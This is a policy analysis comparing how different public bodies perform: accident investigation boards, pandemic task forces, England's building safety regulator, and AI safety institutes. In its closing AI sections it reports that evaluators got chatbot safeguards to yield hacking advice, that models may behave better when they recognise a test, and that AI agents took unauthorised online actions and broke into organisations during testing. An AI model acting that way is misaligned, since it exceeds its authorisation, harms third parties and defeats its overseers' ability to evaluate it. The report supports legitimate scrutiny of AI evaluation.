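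Evidence from Nigeria covers larger projects but can't show cause and effect so clearly. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) used engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 government projects had progressed. Most were construction projects such as roads and buildings, according to *Managing bureaucrats*, a summary by the International Growth Centre, which funded the work. The researchers also surveyed management in the 63 organisations responsible for the projects. Their measure of autonomy combined discretion with some decision authority, because it reflected both how far staff could adapt their work to a particular project and how much say they had in policy.

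The 2013 draft of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* reports that organisations with one standard deviation more autonomy had an 18 per cent higher project completion rate. If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, an organisation one standard deviation above the average ranks higher than about 84 per cent of the others. If an average organisation completed 50 of every 100 projects, one with that much more autonomy would complete 59. Each additional standard deviation of bonuses, targets and monitoring went with 14 per cent fewer completed projects.

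IGC (2014) reports a stronger link between autonomy and completion in organisations where more staff said they had seen corrupt practices, although one might expect autonomy to do most harm there. This would make sense if the corruption was among the superiors who approved the work, as it may have been in Punjab. But staff may also have been more willing to admit seeing corruption in better-run organisations.

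The Nigerian evidence is weaker than the number of projects makes it look, because autonomy varied among 63 organisations, not among 4,700 projects. Ministers may give more freedom to organisations that already perform well, and closer monitoring may be a response to projects that are going badly. The researchers compared similar projects to reduce this problem, but nobody assigned autonomy at random.

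*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, examined 3,600 projects in Ghana's civil service and again found that autonomy went with more completed work, and incentives and monitoring with less. Their 2021 article found that the link with autonomy was stronger for tasks where it was clear afterwards whether officials had finished the job. If that link is causal, autonomy would probably help less in much of regulation, where nobody can easily tell whether an official's decision prevented an accident.

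Greater freedom over purchasing has also had bad results. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), the economist Ferenc Szucs studied a Hungarian reform that let officials avoid open auctions for contracts below a certain value. He found that the extra discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors on average, which favouritism explains better than officials' use of local knowledge. The reform removed the rule that had made officials consider other suppliers, whereas Punjab's officials kept their rules on competition and were only freed from an obstructive approver.

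### Two boards that can't give orders

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation, railway, shipping, road and pipeline accidents. The much smaller Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates explosions, fires and toxic leaks at factories and refineries. Congress created it in 1990 on the NTSB's model, but it did not open until 1998. Each board's main job is to find out why accidents happened and recommend how to prevent others. Neither can fine a company, shut down a plant or write a safety rule. The NTSB does have one minor judicial power, which is to hear appeals from pilots whose licences the aviation regulator has suspended.

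| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 430 | About 40 to 50 |
| Yearly budget | About $140 million | About $14 million |
| Members when full | 5, with five-year terms | 5, with five-year terms |
| Can demand documents and testimony | Yes | Yes |
| Priority over other federal investigators | Usually | No |
| Main regulators must answer its recommendations within | 90 days | 180 days |
| Can order changes | No | No |

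The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation and railway regulators. Congress made it independent in 1975 because its investigators often had to criticise those regulators. The president nominates the members of both boards and the Senate confirms them. Fixed terms give members only partial protection from political pressure. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who sued to get his job back.

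### Obtaining evidence

An accident board needs to see the wreckage before anyone moves it and to question people who may be to blame. The NTSB's investigations have legal priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the attorney general decides, after consulting the board's chair, that someone probably caused the accident on purpose. Airlines must report serious accidents immediately.

The board also uses a "party system", in which manufacturers, airlines, trade unions and the aviation regulator can send technical experts to help gather the facts, while the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. Without these experts, a team of a few hundred could not know every aircraft engine in detail. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that the experts have conflicts of interest when their employers may face large lawsuits, and recommended that the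 board use more independent specialists.

The CSB has similar legal powers, but has found them harder to use. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, it demanded documents from the rig's owner, Transocean, which argued that the board had no jurisdiction over the accident. A federal appeals court ruled for the board only in 2014, and the board published its last reports on the disaster in 2016. By then the government had broken up the offshore regulator and rewritten many of its rules. After a fertiliser store exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, killing 15 people, the CSB complained that criminal investigators had kept its staff away from the site for weeks and disturbed the evidence.

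Some of the difficulty was the CSB's own fault. The law that created it required it to make companies report their accidents, but it issued that rule only in 2020, thirty years later, after a judge ordered it to. Until then it relied largely on news reports and other agencies to learn about accidents. Some AI safety bodies can examine a product only with the maker's consent, so they have even less power to obtain evidence than the CSB had during its dispute with Transocean.

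### Delays and vacancies

Both boards have fallen behind. In 2021 the NTSB had more than 400 investigations that had been open for over two years, and it cleared nearly all of them over the next few years. The CSB had 17 overdue investigations in mid-2022 and finished them by the end of 2023. The NTSB investigates well over a thousand accidents a year, most of them involving small private aircraft, while the CSB takes on only a handful, so its 17 unfinished cases were several years' work.

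The CSB's leadership has been less stable. Its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned in 2015 after members of both parties in Congress accused him of mismanagement and the inspector general found that he had used private email for official business. From May 2020 to February 2022 the board had only one member, Katherine Lemos, although the law provides for five. She resigned in July 2022, a few months after two others joined her.

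Small size makes such problems worse. A team of 15 investigators loses a third of its capacity if five leave, while a team of 150 loses about 3 per cent. A bad chairman can also quarrel with most of a 40-person staff. But the boards differ in too many other ways for their records to show how much size matters. The NTSB is older and has better access to evidence, and voters who fly often have more interest in protecting it than in protecting a board that investigates refineries.

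The Trump administration proposed in 2025 to close the CSB by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated work by the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA. Congress instead gave the board about $14 million for the 2026 financial year, which kept it open. The board has no permanent funding, so Congress must renew its money each year.

### Publishing recommendations

The boards decide for themselves what to publish, and neither needs a regulator's permission to say that the regulator made a mistake. The NTSB says that it has made over 15,000 recommendations and that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of them. The CSB has made about a thousand and closed more than 80 per cent, although it also closes some that the recipient has rejected.

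These rates are poor measures of influence. A board can raise its rate by avoiding difficult requests. If recipients would accept 80 of a board's 100 requests and it drops ten of the other 20, its rate rises from 80 to 89 per cent, but no one is safer. Companies may also have planned some of the changes already. Individual cases are better evidence, especially when a regulator or an industry did something soon after a board asked for it.

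In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. On 11 March the NTSB published an urgent recommendation to close part of a helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced permanent restrictions within days. The FAA had formal authority over the route, but the board had much of the real authority over this decision. The board knew more about the danger, and the FAA had little time to investigate it independently and strong reasons not to risk another collision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior accepts a recommendation under these conditions.

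The CSB has influenced industry too. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, all in or near temporary office trailers beside the unit that exploded. The board asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that writes technical standards, to say how far such trailers should be from dangerous equipment. The institute published new guidance in 2007. Moving trailers was fairly cheap, and if there was another explosion, no company wanted to have to explain why it had left them there.

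### What the missing power costs

In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a safer door lock and vents to protect the floor. The FAA had the power to order both, but its head reached an informal agreement with the manufacturer, which then asked airlines to modify the locks voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

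The board had obtained the evidence and published the right advice, but the FAA, which had the power to give the order, had not given it. Until Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996, the FAA was legally required to do that as well as to make aviation safe. Its interests may have been too close to the manufacturer's for the board's better information to be enough.

Expensive recommendations can also take decades to be adopted. In 1970, after two trains collided in Connecticut, the NTSB began calling for equipment to stop a train automatically if its driver missed a signal. Congress required it on many main lines only in 2008, a month after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The NTSB counted about 150 accidents over those fifty years that the equipment could have prevented. They killed around 300 people.

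The CSB asked OSHA in 2006 for a rule on explosive dust in factories. In 2008 sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA began working on a rule the next year but dropped it in 2017. OSHA may have had other priorities, and a rule for thousands of different factories is much harder to write than a restriction on one helicopter route. But an investigator with the power to write rules would at least not have needed to persuade a second agency.

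Giving the boards that power would create other problems. Companies might share less with an investigator who could shut them down. The boards would also have to consider what each change would cost and whether the money would save more lives elsewhere, which they can now leave largely to regulators. And if one of their own mistaken orders caused an accident, they would have to investigate themselves, a conflict Congress removed when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

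The duty to answer a recommendation is a compromise between advice and the authority to decide. The secretary of transportation must tell the NTSB in writing within 90 days whether the department accepts its advice, and give reasons if it doesn't. A reply can be evasive, but the public can read it after the next accident. Congress could go further and make urgent recommendations take effect automatically unless the regulator rejected them by the deadline. This form of contingent delegation would mainly help when a regulator was slow or had no strong view. A regulator that had already decided to protect a manufacturer, as the FAA seems to have done in 1972, could still reject the recommendation on time.

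## When have task forces outperformed standing agencies?

Task forces have done best when they had to buy or organise something quickly, had plenty of money and left somebody else to judge the result. A task force usually combines one job with a small core team and unusual authority, so we can't tell from its record how much each contributed. The famous successes, the British and American vaccine programmes of 2020, didn't regulate anything. One regulatory example is the specialist unit that England's Building Safety Regulator set up in 2025, but the gains there are less certain than the headline figures suggest.

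### The Vaccine Taskforce

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce inside its business department in April 2020. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) put the Taskforce's staff at the equivalent of 202 full-time people, 80 of them from outside the civil service. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it from May and reported directly to the prime minister, not to the business or health departments. A senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's performance and reported to the business department, although nobody settled the details of that job until November.

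About 190 vaccines were in development worldwide. The Taskforce ruled out any that could not start clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It then cut the list to 23 based on what immune response each vaccine might produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised. It examined 12 of those in detail. By 8 December the government had contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

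The Taskforce wanted several vaccines because any one of them might fail. Suppose each of the five had a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would work is then

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

The Taskforce chose five vaccines of different types, because they might all fail for the same reason if they used the same technology. It also paid £914 million before the regulator had approved any of them, and only one contract promised a full refund if the vaccine failed.

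The Taskforce had less decision authority than its reputation suggests. Any investment above £150 million needed approval from the business department's usual committee and then from a new panel of four ministers, which approved every vaccine contract. The Taskforce got these approvals in seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks. Similarly, in the purchasing experiment in Punjab, officials whose monitors were already prompt gained little from being free of them. The Taskforce probably still had a good deal of real authority over what ministers signed, because it knew much more about vaccines than they did.

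On 2 December 2020 Britain became the first country to approve a vaccine that had completed a large trial, and the health service gave the first dose six days later. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination may have prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. That estimate measures the benefit of vaccines rather than of the Taskforce, since Britain would still have bought some vaccines without the Taskforce, probably later.

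The European Commission, which negotiated on behalf of 27 countries, is the closest comparison. By the end of March 2021, nearly half the people in Britain had received a first dose, compared with about one in eight in the European Union. Most of that gap had closed by the autumn, but a few months mattered a great deal in the winter of 2020. Britain also approved vaccines earlier and delayed second doses to give more people a first, so the Taskforce doesn't explain the whole lead.

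The Taskforce did less well outside its main task. Public Health England, which already helped to run 17 vaccination programmes, complained that the Taskforce's senior groups included nobody with experience of getting vaccines to patients. Public Health England and the health service were regularly represented at senior level only from September, three months before the first dose. The Taskforce was also supposed to help build a permanent vaccine industry. The government spent £93 million so that a manufacturing centre could open a year early, but the expected time saving soon shrank to two or three months, and the centre's owners sold it in 2022 before it opened.

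### Operation Warp Speed

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. It aimed to supply 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, starting by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the scientific work, and an army general, Gustave Perna, ran the logistics. They answered to a board led by the two departments' secretaries. Even the programme's leadership was not especially small. An organisation chart from July 2020 listed about 90 leaders, roughly 60 of them from the defence department, and hundreds of other officials did much of the work.

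The defence department supplied experienced contracting staff, and a wartime procurement law allowed the government to make suppliers fill vaccine orders before other orders. HSToday put the spending on six candidates at more than $10 billion. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the programme chose vaccines that used different technologies, as the British did, and companies saved time by overlapping some trial phases and preparing for mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. GAO found that development otherwise followed traditional practices.

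The FDA authorised two vaccines in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. By the end of January 2021, companies had released about 64 million doses. Comparing the first two vaccines gives a rough test of what the programme contributed. Moderna developed its vaccine with scientists at the National Institutes of Health, a standing agency, and received large sums from the programme for its trials. Pfizer paid for its own development, although it had a $1.95 billion order that depended on success. Its vaccine won authorisation a week before Moderna's. A guaranteed buyer seems to have been enough for Pfizer, a rich company with an experienced partner, while Moderna, a smaller company, needed much more help.

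Distribution went worse. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but about 3 million received a dose. The programme could deliver vaccine to the states, but state and local health departments had to find the staff and clinics, and Congress did not give them most of the money for this until the end of December.

### Money, science and the separate regulators

The Taskforce expected its running costs up to 2022–23 to be £91 million, about 1.5 per cent of the roughly £6.1 billion that the business department wanted for its work. Its decisions may have been excellent, but a team of the same size with £60 million to spend could not have bought five vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

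The science was also unusually ready. Researchers at Oxford had already worked on a vaccine against a related coronavirus, and others had spent decades on the messenger RNA technology that Pfizer and Moderna used. Heather Hallett, the judge who led the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, praised the Taskforce in her *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, but listed it alongside Britain's research infrastructure, existing scientific networks, the government's willingness to risk money and the medicines regulator's approach.

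The National Audit Office notes that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had to approve every COVID-19 vaccine before anyone could use it, and monitored safety afterwards. In the United States, the FDA did the same job. GAO's *Overview of the Four Vaccine Platform Technologies Considered by Operation Warp Speed* (2021) adds that even vaccines with emergency authorisation were expected to go through a full licensing review later. If the UK's Vaccine Taskforce had judged safety itself, it would have had a strong reason to approve vaccines it had already paid for. Agencies that both promote and regulate an industry face the same conflict of interest.

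The regulators' separation from the task forces mattered in practice. In October 2020 the FDA asked companies for about two months of safety data on most trial participants, although the White House had objected that this would cause delay. Separation did not make the regulators slow. Britain's regulator, a permanent agency with a broad mandate over medicines, worked as fast as the task force it was checking. It examined trial data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and was the first in the world to approve Pfizer's vaccine.

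### NHS Test and Trace

The government gave another crisis body many of the same advantages in the month Bingham was appointed. NHS Test and Trace began work in England on 28 May 2020. It was supposed to test people for COVID-19, find those they had met and persuade everyone at risk to stay at home. Its head, Dido Harding, reported to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant.

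| | Vaccine Taskforce | NHS Test and Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Obtain vaccines | Reduce infections and help people return to normal life |
| Central staff | About 200 | About 5,000 |
| Money | £4.6 billion available up to March 2022 | £13.5 billion spent in 2020–21 |
| Head reported to | Prime minister | Prime minister and cabinet secretary |
| Outside help | 80 recruits | 2,239 consultants |
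| Whose cooperation it needed most | Several drug companies | Millions of people and their local councils |

Test and Trace had a powerful sponsor, emergency purchasing powers and far more money than the Taskforce, but neither a small team nor a simple goal. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) found that consultants still made up 45 per cent of its central staff in April 2021.

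The early results of England's test and trace service were poor. The National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020) found that the government had hired 18,000 call handlers on contracts that fixed their number for three months. In mid-June the handlers were busy for 1 per cent of their paid time. The service then failed to prepare for the return of schools and universities. The share of people tested in person in the community who got their results within 24 hours fell from 93 per cent in June to 14 per cent by mid-October. Between May and early November the service reached 66 per cent of infected people's close contacts, short of the minimum of 80 per cent that the government's scientific advisers wanted.

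Moving quickly also had drawbacks. The service did not set out its reasons for running tracing nationally in a business case until September. Local councils had traced contacts in earlier outbreaks, but the government did not consider using their staff as call handlers. An internal review of 15 other countries found that none had outsourced the expansion of tracing to private firms.

Performance later improved. From December the service reached at least 84 per cent of contacts each week, and by the end of April 2021 it returned 90 per cent of those in-person results within a day. The Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that Hallett judged the system "extremely effective" once ministers had set it up, but criticised the lack of planning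 and the failure to work with local authorities.

It is harder to say how many infections the service prevented, because each step depended on the one before. Suppose that 40 per cent of infected people take a test, the service reaches 85 per cent of them, it finds 90 per cent of their contacts, and half of those contacts stay at home. It then isolates

0.40 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 15 per cent

of the contacts it is trying to isolate. Finding every contact would raise this only to 17 per cent. In surveys, only a minority of people with symptoms said they had asked for a test, and no reporting line to the prime minister could make the rest do so.

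The service estimated that testing, tracing and isolation together had cut the number of people each case infected by 18 to 33 per cent in October 2020. Most of the reduction came from people who stayed at home as soon as they felt ill, and the service assumed in its model that none of them would have done so otherwise, so the true effect was probably smaller.

### The Building Safety Regulator

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with flammable cladding, killed 72 people. Parliament responded by creating the Building Safety Regulator within the Health and Safety Executive. Since October 2023 anyone in England has needed the regulator's approval before starting work on a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, a stage called gateway 2. The regulator is supposed to decide on applications for new buildings within 12 weeks.

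The regulator soon fell far behind. For each application, it assembled a new team of building inspectors, fire officers and engineers, many of whom worked for other organisations. In August 2025 it set up an Innovation Unit, with its own specialists, to handle new buildings. At the time, the median approval took 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39 per cent of applications (Housing Today, 2026). In January 2026 ministers moved the whole regulator into a new body of its own.

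| Twelve weeks to | Decisions on new buildings | Approved | Median approval time | Undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | 39% | 43 weeks | 152 (on 1 October) |
| 25 February 2026 | 108 | – | – | 155 |
| 1 August 2026 | 45 | 91% | 22 weeks | – |
| 1 November 2026 | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks | 183 |

The latest figures, from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), look like a triumph for a small specialist team. Median approval time has fallen by more than half, although it is still well above the legal limit. But the regulator made far fewer decisions on new buildings in the autumn than it had in the winter, while the number of undecided cases grew. The time needed to clear a queue is roughly

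undecided cases / decisions per week.

The November figures imply that the queue would take 183 / 3.5 ≈ 52 weeks to clear, or about 39 weeks if as many applicants withdraw or fail the initial checks as did in the summer. The February figures, from the Building Safety Regulator's *building control approval application data December 2025 to February 2026* (2026), imply 155 / 9 ≈ 17 weeks. Median approval times don't measure how long the queue would take to clear, because they cover only finished cases.

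Part of the change has benign causes. More than half the decisions in the winter were on old cases, which the regulator was clearing in bulk. Developers also rushed to apply before a new levy on buildings began on 1 October 2026, submitting 64 applications in September compared with 17 in July. Only six applications arrived in October, so the queue may shrink again. But the regulator will have to decide cases much faster than it did that autumn to give September's applicants an answer in 20 weeks.

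#### Extra staff or easier cases?

The Innovation Unit had additional staff, so some of the gain may have come simply from hiring, as it did at the FDA. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* reports that the regulator placed 36 building inspectors, 20 structural engineers and eight fire specialists in the unit and in the team that deals with repairs to dangerous cladding, but it does not give separate figures for each.

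The cases were different too. When the unit opened, the old teams kept 91 applications, many already late, and the unit received mostly new ones. Complex buildings later went into a separate category. The Fire Industry Association's *Gateway 2 Approvals Rise to 82% Reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026) states that the 91 per cent approval rate covers only non-complex cases, so comparing it with the earlier 39 per cent may not be fair.

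Rejecting bad applications before they count as decisions can also raise the approval rate. FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, counted 15 applications for new buildings that were invalid or withdrawn in the twelve weeks to 1 August, in addition to the 45 that the regulator decided. Including invalid and withdrawn applications lowers the approval rate from 91 to 68 per cent for new buildings and from 77 to 30 per cent for internal refurbishments. Early rejection may be a sensible use of engineers' time, but it still leaves the applicant without approval.

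Refurbishments, which had no Innovation Unit, are a useful comparison. Their approval rate rose from 77 to 91 per cent between the summer and the autumn, so better applications or a change in how the regulator treated them could also explain much of the rise for new buildings. But the median approval time for refurbishments fell only from 32 weeks to 30, while approvals for new buildings became much faster over the year. This difference is the best evidence that the unit saved time. The unit took a while to raise approvals, however. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data March 2026* (2026) gives its approval rate as only 61 per cent in the first three months of 2026.

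The old organisation was already speeding up when the unit opened. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025), the regulator made a record 209 decisions of all kinds in August 2025. The 403 decisions in the twelve weeks to November 2026 average about 146 a month. August 2025 was an exceptional month, but the later figure is not evidence that the reforms made the whole regulator more productive.

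Nobody can yet say whether the buildings are safer. A regulator's approval rate can rise because builders submit better applications or because the regulator asks fewer questions. Inspectors will learn more when the buildings are complete and need a final certificate, but by November 2026 no new building approved at gateway 2 had reached that stage.

The regulator's move out of the Health and Safety Executive is even harder to assess. It narrowed the mandate of the organisation that contains the regulator but left the regulator's own duties and legal powers much the same. It also came five months after the Innovation Unit opened, and new managers had arrived in the meantime.

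### Conditions for success

A task force needs a deliverable that outsiders can check and that is close to the outcome the public wants. An approved vaccine met both conditions. Test and Trace also met one checkable target, which was to have the capacity to process 500,000 tests a day by the end of October 2020. But laboratories had used an average of only 68 per cent of their capacity since May, and people registered only 14 per cent of the 691 million rapid tests the service later distributed as used. The service had increased its output without knowing how much it had reduced infections. The Innovation Unit has a similar weakness, because outsiders can count its approvals but not the fires they prevent.

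A task force needs access to money before it knows exactly what it will buy. The business department went back to the Treasury for more money as its estimates changed, and could move funds from cancelled factories to vaccine contracts. But the Treasury would not pay for anything after 2022–23, which suited buying vaccines better than building a permanent industry. A large budget is not enough, since Test and Trace had difficulties even though it left £8.7 billion unspent in its first financial year.

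Outside experts help when they have done the same kind of work before. The Vaccine Taskforce recruited people who knew how drug companies develop and manufacture vaccines. Test and Trace hired management consultants quickly but made too little use of the councils that knew how to trace contacts. Experts from industry bring conflicts of interest, and 38 people in the Taskforce had declared at least one by December 2020. That risk is easier to accept when the experts are buying products that a separate regulator will check than when they are the regulators.

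Both British bodies reported to the prime minister, so a powerful sponsor does not guarantee success. It may still be necessary, because the Taskforce needed four ministers to approve contracts within days. The sponsor also has to stay until the job is finished or until others are bound to finish it. GAO records that the US government dropped the name Operation Warp Speed when the administration changed in January 2021. Vaccines kept arriving because the companies had signed contracts and the two departments still managed those contracts. A body that restrains companies has no such contracts to keep its work going after its sponsor leaves. This could be a problem for a body that depends on a single president, such as the new US Super Intelligence Force.

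The handover should begin before the task force has finished. By August 2020 three British health bodies had each set up a separate board to plan vaccinations, and ministers did not put one person in charge until September. The plan worked, but with little time to spare. Test and Trace had to merge into a new health agency while it was still responding to the pandemic, and the National Audit Office warned that this could distract its staff. A regulator's work never ends, so a temporary body has to become permanent, as Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce did, or pass its work to an agency that can keep the specialists. The Innovation Unit avoids some of this difficulty because it is already inside the regulator that will need it.

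## How have AI safety bodies of different designs performed?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a better public record than its American and European counterparts, even though it can't order a company to do anything. The American centre does similar work with much less money, and in June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its results. The European Union's AI Office gained strong legal powers in August 2026, but has so far used them mainly to ask companies questions. This comparison is based on the bodies' outputs, and nobody has shown that any of them has reduced the harm that AI does.

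All three bodies have at least some staff working on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The bodies changed a lot during 2026, so the table gives dates.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research and testing on serious security risks | Testing and standards, mainly for national security risks | Enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI, and promoting AI |
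| Staff | About 100 (May 2026) | Probably about 30 (July 2026) | About 145 (August 2026), some 36 of them on the most capable models |
| Money | About £66m a year, with £120m more announced in October 2026 | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan spread over two years | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Legal powers over companies | None | None | Binding powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Access to leaders | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister (May 2026) | No permanent director, and staff report informally to the White House (November 2026) | Belongs to the Commission, which takes the formal decisions |
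| Public record | Flaws found in every leading model it tested (May 2026) | No published assessments since June 2026 | First formal requests for information in August 2026 |

### The British institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had promised in 2023 would have the Vaccine Taskforce's agility and authority. The New York Times traces it to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the speed of AI progress had surprised even them. In November he announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, which could test models and advise ministers but had no power to regulate.

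In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and narrowed its stated mandate. The announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chairman, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, ministers had excluded subjects that AISI was hardly working on and added a new one, crime. Its results since are therefore weak evidence for narrow mandates.

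On the same day, Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. A unit other than AISI had negotiated it, so AISI's testers did not have to promote a company whose models they were testing. But the same minister was responsible for both units, which is a milder form of the conflict of interest that oil and nuclear regulators used to have.

AISI's roughly 100 staff came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and many turned down far higher pay. Hogarth, a technology investor, had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. Even if all 100 earned the maximum, their pay would come to only

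100 × £145,000 = £14.5 million.

Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, more than four times as much. Most of the difference presumably pays for computing and outside research. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, AISI is a small team with a large budget, and its results may owe as much to its budget as to its small size.

The government added to that budget in October 2026. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for AISI, part of an AI package that the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* values at more than £600 million. If spread evenly over three years, the £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent. The new money cannot explain anything AISI did before then.

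Companies voluntarily let AISI test their models, and they don't tell its researchers how they trained the models. AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can judge only part of its work.

### Judging an evaluator's work

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing at the time. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

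Speed matters in testing models because a report is much less useful once a newer model has replaced the one tested. But the six days are the gap between two announcements. AISI may have had the model for some time before the first, so the figure doesn't show how long testing took. An evaluator that depends on a company's consent can also work only as fast as the company allows.

Another obvious measure is the number of flaws an evaluator finds. By May 2026, AISI had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested. One of its teams took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice. The team reports such problems to the company, which tries to fix them and tells AISI what it has done.

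Developers give AISI some of the credit for finding flaws in their models. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, tests and risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is better evidence than AISI's own claims, because companies have little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their own products. However, they choose which testers to mention, and may like to advertise that they cooperate with a government. The American centre could also have found flaws that the companies preferred to keep secret.

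A list of known flaws doesn't reveal how many others remain. Two evaluators could estimate this by testing the same model without comparing notes, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that the first evaluator finds 12 flaws and the second finds 8, of which 4 are on the first one's list. The first has found half of the second's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total

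12 × 8 / 4 = 24.

The two evaluators have found 16 flaws between them, so about 8 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both tend to find the easiest flaws. AISI and the American centre have already agreed to share research and testing, so they could try this if companies gave both the same access.

Another useful measure would be how long the same team takes to break the safeguards of successive models. If a team needed 6 hours for one version and 60 for the next, the safeguards would probably have improved, unless the team had run out of ideas. This is closer to measuring an outcome than counting flaws is, although a criminal with a different method may still get past safeguards that withstood AISI's attempts for 60 hours.

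Some of AISI's work measures what models can do rather than what is wrong with them. In the spring of 2026, it found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would usually take about 20 hours. Results like this help banks and ministers prepare even if no developer changes anything.

All these measures depend on the quality of the tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) booking a flight. An evaluator who checks only that it booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which AISI is studying. If they do, an evaluator could find nothing wrong with a model that is dangerous in use.

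An evaluator also has to keep its own tests from doing harm. In July 2026, agents in AISI's tests took actions online that AISI had not authorised. Private companies had more serious failures that month. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its models had broken into three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. A body that runs more realistic tests on more capable models will find more, but it will also risk more harm, so its record should include its accidents as well as its discoveries.

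### The American centre

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the same summit where Britain announced its own. Rob Reich, a philosopher whom Stanford University lent to the government at no charge, joined the following April. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), he recalls being about the fifth employee. He says Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so it relied on what was left in the Commerce Department's budget.

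The leading companies had already agreed to let the government test their models before release. Reich thinks they agreed easily because they could then say that someone else was checking their work, which might also help them if an AI disaster led to lawsuits. The institute's staff worried that people would take its few, narrow tests as a certificate of safety, and repeatedly said that they were not. A company's willingness to let an evaluator test its models is therefore a poor sign of how much good the evaluator does.

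In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Transformer reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would mean the centre had at most about 33.

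The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November AP reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute was running it.

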